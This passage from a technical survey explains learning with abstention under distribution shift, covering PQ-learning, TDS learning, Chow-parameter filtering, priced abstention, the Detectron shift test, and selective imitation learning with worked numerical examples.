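The division uses a branching program, adapted from a boosting method that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published in 2005. Its nodes form a triangle, with one node on the top level, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. Each input starts at the top and moves down one level at a time, going left or right according to the weak distinguisher at its current node. Added coin tosses keep each distinguisher from sending nearly everything the same way, so inputs from P tend to move right and those from Q left. Going left and then right leads to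 the same node as going right and then left, so T levels contain about T²/2 nodes instead of 2ᵀ.

An input stops when it reaches a node that belongs to one of three kinds of region:

- **Few inputs from P reach it.** The PQ-learner rejects the whole region.
- **Few inputs from Q reach it.** The PQ-learner accepts the region and always predicts 1 there.
- **The TDS learner accepts.** The PQ-learner accepts the region and uses the TDS learner's classifier.

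Inputs that reach the bottom level have moved left or right so many times that their position almost always shows which distribution they came from. The learner rejects those on the left and accepts those on the right.

In a slightly simplified version, the PQ-learner rejects a region if its probability under P is at most ε times its probability under Q, so rej_P ≤ ε by the same sum as for the ideal set S*. By that sum with P and Q exchanged, the regions that inputs from Q rarely reach have total probability at most ε under Q, so they add at most ε to err_Q even if every prediction there is wrong. Each of the TDS learner's classifiers is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from Q in its own region, which adds at most another ε, so err_Q ≤ 2ε. The full proof gives the same result with larger constants.

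The conversion is far too slow to use. If the TDS learner needs m examples in total, each level moves an input in the right direction with an advantage of only about 1/m, so the average drift after T levels is about T/m. Random variation is about √T, so T has to be well above m² before the drift dominates. The algorithm uses on the order of m²·ln(1/ε) levels. With m = 1,000 and ε = 5%, that is about three million levels and 4.5 trillion nodes, ignoring constants. Classifying one new input can require running the TDS learner once per level, because the distinguisher at each node is the TDS learner with the new input inserted into its test batch.

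### What this means for halfspaces

The equivalence matters mainly because hardness results for PQ-learning also apply to TDS learning. Before 2026, no one had ruled out a fast TDS learner for halfspaces that works under every P. Klivans and colleagues show that reaching error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces takes more than polynomial time.

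Assuming a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary, doesn't help here, although it often makes halfspaces easier to learn. Every conjunction of bits is a halfspace with a reasonable margin, since it is true exactly when the number of selected bits that are 1 exceeds a threshold just below their total. Restricting P to a region doesn't reduce the margin, so the conversion still works, and a fast TDS learner for halfspaces with a margin would lead to a fast algorithm for DNF formulas.

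But a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian, so the conversion doesn't apply to a TDS learner that works only when P is Gaussian. Whether the two models are equivalent for a fixed P is an open question. Fast algorithms may therefore still exist when P is well behaved, even if Q is arbitrary.

### Sandwiching polynomials

These algorithms replace the unknown target f with polynomials in the v coordinates of the input. Two polynomials p_down and p_up sandwich f if

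p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x,

and the gap between them is small on average under P. In L1 sandwiching, the average of p_up(x) − p_down(x) must be small. In L2 sandwiching, the average of its square must be small.

For example, let f be a conjunction of 100 bits, and let P be uniform over all strings. The exact polynomial for f is the product of those bits, which has degree 100. But we can take p_down to be zero and p_up to be the product of seven of the bits. This product is never below f, because all seven bits are 1 whenever f is 1. It equals 1 on one string in 128, so polynomials of degree at most 7 achieve an average gap below 0.8%.

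The inequalities must hold for every x, including inputs that P almost never produces, because Q may consist entirely of such inputs. An approximation that is accurate on average under P could be very wrong on these inputs.

In the conjunction example, the L1 and L2 gaps are equal because the gap is always 0 or 1. They can differ greatly when the gap is occasionally large. If the gap is 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01 but its average square is 1. L1 sandwiching therefore often works with polynomials of much lower degree than L2 sandwiching needs. A lower degree reduces the running time, which grows with the number of coefficients, and a polynomial of degree ℓ in v variables has up to about vˡ of them.

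### Removing outliers

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first PQ-learners for such training distributions whose running time is not exponential in a power of v. For halfspaces with noiseless labels and a Gaussian P, the running time is v raised to an exponent of order log(1/ε). With noisy labels, the exponent is of order 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For decision trees of size s under the uniform distribution on bits, the exponent is of order log(s/ε).

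The method looks for a low-degree polynomial p whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than under P. It can do this quickly with standard linear algebra. If such a p exists, p(x)² must be very large on a set of inputs that are far more common in the test batch than under P. The learner rejects every input where p(x)² exceeds a suitable threshold, then searches again. When no such polynomial remains, a classifier that is accurate under P is also accurate on the accepted part of Q, provided f has L2 sandwiching polynomials with bounded coefficients.

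For some classes, though, the best known L2 polynomials have a very high degree. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* showed in May 2026 that L1 sandwiching is enough, with no bound on the coefficients. Its learner first fits a classifier h to the training labels by polynomial regression. It then filters the test inputs using averages of h(x)·p(x) and (1 − h(x))·p(x), instead of averages of p(x)² alone. If p is a single product of coordinates, the average of h(x)·p(x) is a Chow parameter, named after C. K. Chow, who studied abstention in the 1950s.

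The filter allows these averages to be up to R times as large on accepted test inputs as under P, where R = 1/ρ and ρ is the rejection budget. Requiring them to be equal would be too strict. Suppose P is uniform from −1 to 1, Q is uniform from 0 to 1, and h predicts 1 for positive numbers. The average of h is one half under P and 1 under Q. A learner that rejects little of P has to accept nearly all of Q, so it can't make the two averages match.

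### One filtering step

Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, P is uniform, and h predicts 1 if more than 50 bits are 1. In the test set, 80% of the inputs come from P, and a spammer sends the other 20%, each with exactly 80 ones. The rejection budget is 20%, so R = 5.

1. **Find a polynomial.** Suppose the search returns p(x) = (k − 50)²/25, where k is the number of ones in x. This has degree 2. Under P, the average of h(x)·p(x) is 0.5. Each of the spammer's inputs has a value of 36, so the average over the test inputs is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 36 = 7.6. This is about 15 times the average under P, well above the permitted factor of 5.
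2. **Choose a threshold.** The learner looks for the lowest threshold above which the share of test inputs is at least five times the share of P, plus a tiny allowance. At 58 or more ones, the shares are 25.3% of the test inputs and 6.7% of P, so the ratio is too low. At 59 or more, they are 23.5% and 4.4%, which is enough.
3. **Reject.** The learner rejects every string with at least 59 ones, including all of the spammer's inputs, and searches again among the remaining test inputs.

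A suitable threshold always exists. The average of a nonnegative quantity is the area under the curve that shows the share of inputs above each threshold. If the test curve were never more than five times as high as the curve for P, the test average couldn't be more than five times as large either.

The share of the test batch that each step rejects is at least R times the share of P it rejects. As with Rejectron's weight Λ, the steps together therefore reject at most about 1/R of P, the budget ρ. In the example, the remaining test inputs all came from P, so the filter stops after rejecting 4.4% of P.

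### Why one-sided averages are enough

When the filter stops, h can make two kinds of error on accepted test inputs. The first is predicting 1 where f is 0. On these inputs, p_down is at most 0, so h(x)·(1 − p_down(x)) is at least 1. On all other inputs this product is at least 0, because p_down is at most f, which is at most 1. The share of such errors is therefore at most the average of h·(1 − p_down) over the accepted part of Q.

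That average involves only h and a nonnegative polynomial of low degree, so the filter ensures that it is at most about R times the same average under P. Under P, replacing p_down with f changes the average by at most the L1 gap. The same argument with (1 − h)·p_up covers the inputs where h predicts 0 but f is 1. Adding the two gives, in the realizable setting and up to small sampling errors,

err_Q ≤ R·(err_P + 2·gap).

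With R = 5, an error rate of 0.4% on P and a gap of 0.3%, err_Q is at most about 5%. The learner doesn't need access to p_down or p_up, because the filter's guarantee covers any fixed pair of polynomials of the right degree. The 2024 method controls averages of *squared* polynomials, so it needs the squared gap to be small.

### How much faster it is

The table compares running times for fixed error and rejection rates, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors in the exponents. A polynomial threshold rule outputs 1 wherever a given polynomial is positive, so a rule of degree 1 is a halfspace.

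| Class | Training distribution P | Best earlier PQ-learner | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold rules of degree 2 | uniform on bits | 2ᵛ | polynomial in v |
| Polynomial threshold rules of any fixed degree | Gaussian | exponential in a power of v | polynomial in v |
| Any function of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave, centered and scaled | none | polynomial in v |
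| DNF formulas with s terms | uniform on bits | v^(√s) | v^(log² s) |

The result for DNF formulas essentially matches what is known for ordinary PAC learning under the uniform distribution. The method also covers constant-depth circuits. Klivans and colleagues describe this class as having a fast TDS learner but no known fast PQ-learner under the uniform distribution.

These results improve how the running time grows, but most of the algorithms are still impractical. For DNF formulas, log² s is smaller than √s only when s is above about 65,000, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants. For threshold rules of degree 2 on bits, the known degree of the sandwiching polynomials is of order 1/(ερ)⁹. When ε and ρ are both 10%, the running time is v raised to a power of about 10¹⁸. The 2024 result for noiseless halfspaces is much closer to practical use, since log(1/ε) is only about 3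 when ε is 5%, although the constant in the exponent also matters.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* leaves open whether fast PQ-learning requires sandwiching polynomials at all.

### Asking for labels in advance

The other way to avoid the hardness makes no assumptions about P or Q, but lets the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues give such an algorithm for halfspaces in v dimensions that runs in time polynomial in v, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The learner receives labeled inputs from P and can also ask for the label of any other point in the space, including points that P would never produce, but it must stop asking before it sees any test inputs.

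Because of the extra labels, the algorithm doesn't need the test inputs. It chooses h and S in advance and, with high probability, meets Rivest and Sloan's standard of no errors on any accepted input. Earlier work had proved exponential lower bounds for learners that do this by asking for labels, but only when their queries must stay within a ball of limited radius.

Suppose first that the boundary passes through the origin. The label of x then depends only on the sign of w·x, where w is an unknown unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. We can scale every input to length 1 without changing its label, and |w·x| is then its margin.

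To estimate w, the learner draws random points from a Gaussian and queries their labels. It negates the points labeled negative, then averages all the points. The components along the boundary cancel, so the average points in the direction of w. With enough queries, the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w for any chosen margin γ. The learner answers on x only if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. Since w·x differs from ŵ·x by at most γ/3, both have the same sign, and the answer is correct. Every input with a margin of at least γ passes this test.

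This would be useless if nearly all of P lay close to the boundary, so the algorithm first spreads out the training inputs using a Forster transform. It applies a linear map and rescales the results to length 1, choosing the map so that the inputs are spread roughly evenly over all directions. The labels still follow a halfspace through the origin, though with a different w. The average of (w·x)² is now at least 1/(2v). Since (w·x)² is at most 1, at least a fraction 1/(4v) of the inputs have a margin of 1/(2√v) or more. In 100 dimensions, at least 0.25% of the inputs have a margin of at least 0.05.

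The learner classifies these inputs, removes them from the training set, and repeats with a new transform for the rest. If so many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that they can't be spread out evenly, it works within that subspace first. After at most about 4v·ln(2/ε) rounds, less than a fraction ε/2 of the training inputs remain. To classify a new input, the learner applies the transforms in order and uses the first answer it gets. If no round gives an answer, it rejects the input. The same method handles a boundary that doesn't pass through the origin if each input is given an extra coordinate equal to 1.

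With v = 100 and ε and δ both at 5%, the published algorithm takes up to about 1,480 rounds, with about 1.3 billion queries per round, or up to about two trillion in total. Its constants are probably much larger than necessary. Another problem is that, for images, the learner would ask people to label random arrays of pixels, which usually have no meaningful label. The method suits problems where a computer program or a measurement can supply the correct label for any input.

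## Later uses: priced abstention, shift detection and imitation learning

Rejectron searches for a rule that fits the training data but differs from h on many test inputs. Researchers have since used this search for other purposes, first in a version of the problem that penalizes every abstention.

### A fixed price for each abstention

PQ-learning limits rejections on P, but in practice a user has to deal with rejected test inputs. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade therefore returned to Chow's scoring, in which a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount α. If abstaining means that a second doctor reads a scan, and this is considered a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, α is 0.1.

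The learner fits h to the training data and then chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining on each test input xᵢ. If g is the correct rule, the average loss on a batch of n test inputs is

(1/n)·Σᵢ [α·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·|g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)|].

f is unknown, but it must be one of the rules in C that fit the training labels. The learner therefore chooses the probabilities that minimize the worst-case loss over these rules. This calculation uses only the training data and the test batch, so the learner doesn't need to estimate P or Q.

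For given probabilities aᵢ, Rejectron's search finds the worst rule with one ERM call, using a weight of 1 − aᵢ on each test input. The worst-case loss is convex in the probabilities, so a standard optimization method can minimize it with a polynomial number of ERM calls.

The guarantee is easiest to prove in the batch model. Suppose an adversary has changed a fraction γ of a true batch z. The learner could abstain on exactly the changed inputs, if only it knew which they were. The worst-case loss of that choice is at most αγ plus the largest fraction of z on which h and another rule that fits the training data disagree. The learner minimizes the worst-case loss over all choices, so it does at least as well without knowing which inputs changed. The random-split argument bounds the disagreement on z, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

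αγ + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 5%, α = 0.1 and a tenth of the batch changed, this is about 1.4%. Rejectron's batch theorem allows errors on 5.9% of the batch and rejections on 15.9%, which would total 7.5% if each rejection again counts as a tenth of an error.

For arbitrary P and Q, the term α·|P − Q| in the bound given earlier is needlessly large when Q is merely more concentrated than P. Kalai and Kanade also prove a sharper version. For any k ≥ 1, the average loss is at most

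α·D_k + 2dk·log₂(3n)/n, where D_k is the sum of max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0) over all x.

When k = 1, D_k is the total variation distance. In the mushroom example, it is 0.91, but D₁₀ is 0.1 because only the new species is more than ten times as common in the test images as in training. With α = 0.1 and the same d and n as before, the bound is 9.5% for k = 1 and 4.6% for k = 10.

### The same batch under two rules

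A small example shows how the price changes what the learner rejects. As in the earlier run by hand, C contains the intervals of whole numbers from 1 to 20, the training inputs are 2, 4, 6, 8, 14, 16, 18 and 20, all labeled 0, and h labels everything 0. The test batch now contains 3, 5, 15 and 17 once each and 11 four times. The true interval can contain at most one of these five numbers, because a training input labeled 0 lies between any two of them.

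With a tolerance of 0.25, Rejectron rejects 11 because an interval around it scores 4/8. Every other number scores 1/8, so Rejectron stops and accepts the rest. At a price of 0.3, its total loss on the batch could reach 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2.

The priced learner also accepts the four single numbers, but it abstains on each copy of 11 with probability 3/4. Wherever the true interval lies, the expected number of abstentions is three and the expected number of errors is at most one, for a total loss of at most 1.9. Accepting one copy of 11 on average doesn't raise the worst-case loss, because a mistake on 3 would already add as much. If the price of abstaining falls to 0.1, the learner abstains on the whole batch, for a total of 0.8. Rejectron would still reject only the copies of 11, with a possible loss of 1.4.

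### What the price changes

A priced learner can also provide a PQ guarantee on average. Kalai and Kanade give it a test batch drawn mostly from P, with only a small share λ from Q, and set the price to about λ. A low total loss keeps rej_P low, because most abstentions on this batch would fall on inputs from P, and it also limits err_Q, because the loss includes errors on the inputs from Q. The bound on rej_P + err_Q is then about λ plus a term of order d/(nλ), up to a logarithm. The best λ is of order √(d/n), which gives the same rate as Rejectron. Conversely, Rejectron's guarantee implies a bound on the priced loss, but with √(d/n) in place of d/n.

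The method extends to linear regression, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not cover. The labels are noisy numbers between −1 and 1, and the average label of an input x is w·x for an unknown vector w. The loss for an answer is the squared difference between the prediction and w·x. The average loss is at most α·|P − Q| plus a term of order (log n)/√n. The classification version finds the worst rule by flipping labels, which requires binary labels. For linear functions, the search instead amounts to optimizing a quadratic function over the intersection of two ellipsoids, which can be done in polynomial time. The regression version therefore doesn't depend on solving an NP-hard problem, whereas the classification version still needs an exact ERM.

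Classifying a later input takes more work than with Rejectron, because the learner must add it to the batch and solve the whole problem again.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A hospital may only want to know whether its classifier still works on new patients. In 2022, Ginsberg and colleagues built a statistical test for this, the Detectron, and they call Rejectron their primary motivation. The test takes a classifier h already in use, its training data and a small set of unlabeled test inputs.

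The test trains a second classifier to match the training labels and disagree with h on the test inputs. With more than two classes, training pushes the second classifier to spread its probability evenly over every class except the one h chose. As in Rejectron, the test then repeats this process on the test inputs where no classifier has yet disagreed with h, training up to five classifiers. The test statistic is the fraction of test inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with h.

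A high fraction alone is weak evidence of a shift, because large neural networks can overfit. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early and repeat the procedure 100 times on equally small sets of fresh inputs from P. They report a shift only if the fraction for the test inputs is higher than in 95% of these runs, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% when Q equals P.

A second version averages the predictions of h and the new classifiers and uses entropy to measure how uncertain the average is on each input. It reports a shift if these entropies differ enough between the test inputs and fresh inputs from P.

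They tested both versions on three shifts that lower the original classifier's accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs collected to closely resemble CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the UCI heart-disease data come from different health systems. The table shows how often the entropy version detected each shift in 100 trials, with the best of seven alternatives in parentheses.

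| Shift | 10 test inputs | 20 test inputs | 50 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Camelyon17 | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| UCI heart disease | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

The advantage is largest for the hospital data with 10 or 20 inputs. On CIFAR-10.1, the differences with that many inputs are within the sampling error of about five percentage points. The version based on disagreement alone did about as well on the slides but worse on the heart data, where it detected 57% of shifts with 20 inputs. These results are from 2022, and the alternatives were the leading methods at the time.

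Since all three shifts were harmful, the detection rates don't show whether the test would also flag a harmless one. The false-alarm rate covers only the case where Q equals P. The test gives no bound on h's error rate when it detects no shift. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, it can miss harmful shifts if the training data don't narrow the choice of classifier enough.

Unlike Rejectron, the test decides about a whole set of inputs, so an alarm could lead a hospital to withdraw a classifier that works for most of its patients. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that people in places where the test raises an alarm may then receive worse care. When they trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm on images of people with darker skin.

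*Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization* describes a related method that evaluates each input individually. It trains a classifier to be less confident on the unlabeled test inputs, rather than to disagree with another classifier. It detected unfamiliar inputs better than six other methods on nine of ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data sets.

### Handing control back to an expert

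In imitation learning, a learner watches an expert and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy for driving on dry roads may fail on ice, where the same turn of the wheel has a different effect. *Learning When to Stop* (May 2026) lets the learner stop partway through an episode, for example to hand the car back to its driver.

The learner receives complete demonstrations from the training environment, including the expert's actions. From the new environment, it receives only the sequences of states that the same expert passed through. For instance, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the wheel. This setup requires an expert who already performs well in the new environment.

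Suppose the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class. The learner picks a base policy and a set of other policies, called validators, that all fit every demonstration. It follows the base policy until it reaches a state where at least one validator would take a different action, and stops there. If it stops before it has departed from the expert's policy, the expert takes over in a state that the expert could have reached alone.

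Running Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but the errors could add up over the H steps of an episode. The number of demonstrations needed would then grow with H², a factor of a million for an episode of 1,000 steps. *Learning When to Stop* avoids this factor by choosing validators for whole episodes.

A small set is enough, by symmetry. If we draw K + 1 policies at random from any one distribution over the policies that fit the demonstrations and use K of them as validators, the remaining policy is equally likely to be any of the K + 1. The chance that it departs from the base policy before all the validators do is therefore at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some way of choosing K validators at random achieves this bound against every policy that fits, including the expert's. With 19 validators, the learner stops too late on at most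 5% of the observed test episodes on average. The algorithm combines several such sets to make a bad draw unlikely.

The theorem bounds, with high probability, how often the learner stops in the training environment and its regret in the new environment. Regret is how much the learner's cost exceeds the expert's up to the point where the learner stops. With about 22,000 policies, 100,000 episodes from each environment and δ = 5%, the learner stops in at most 4.4% of training episodes, and its regret is at most about 18% of the highest possible cost of an episode. Episode length affects the bounds only through that highest cost and the size of the policy class.

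As in PQ-learning, nothing limits how often the learner stops in a very different environment. For similar environments, *Learning When to Stop* bounds the stopping rate using the total variation distance between the expert's state sequences in the two environments, much like the bound on rej_Q. The bound has an additional term because a wrong action can take the learner to states the expert would never have reached.

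### Experts who vary or don't fit the class

If the expert sometimes acts at random, two policies may differ slightly at every step, with no single difference large enough to be a warning sign. The learner then adds up the differences between the base policy's action probabilities and those of each validator, and stops when the total for any validator passes a threshold. This version needs far more data. Its general bound is on the order of 1/ε⁵ labeled demonstrations, or 3.2 million for ε = 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is well above the lower bound of order 1/ε³ given earlier. No one has found an efficient way to choose the validators using an ERM.

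If the expert is deterministic but outside the policy class, the bounds on stopping and regret include a term of order √Δ, similar to the √η term for noisy labels. Here Δ is the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in an episode, measured in whichever environment makes this more likely. A similar result holds when the two environments have different experts.

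The experiment used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The training environment had no wind, while the test environment had a steady sideways wind and a stronger initial push. Each of 20 trials used 30 demonstrations and 30 unlabeled test episodes. The researchers sampled policies that roughly fit the demonstrations and kept the three that disagreed most with the base policy on the test episodes. They used this procedure in place of the algorithm in the theorem.

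With a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in wind, and the cost in the test environment was lower than with the base policy alone. With higher thresholds, it handed over less often and the cost rose toward the base policy's. A user would have to set the threshold without seeing any costs from the new environment. The experiment shows that the idea can work in one simulated task but doesn't test the bounds.

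### What remains of the original guarantee

Of these later uses, selective imitation is closest to PQ-learning. It replaces errors with regret and rejection with stopping. It also keeps the square-root rate for deterministic experts, but it is limited to finite policy classes and needs recordings of an expert acting in the new environment.

Priced abstention drops the separate limit on rejections from P. In return, it achieves the d/n rate when P and Q are equal and allows direct control over the balance between errors and abstentions. Its guarantee for arbitrary Q holds only on average, but its guarantee for altered batches holds with high probability.

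The shift test uses Rejectron's search but keeps neither of its bounds. Its 5% false-alarm rate resembles a limit on rej_P that applies to whole test sets, but the test has no counterpart to the bound on err_Q. However, it works with ordinary neural networks and as few as ten test inputs, for which Rejectron's theorem gives no guarantee.
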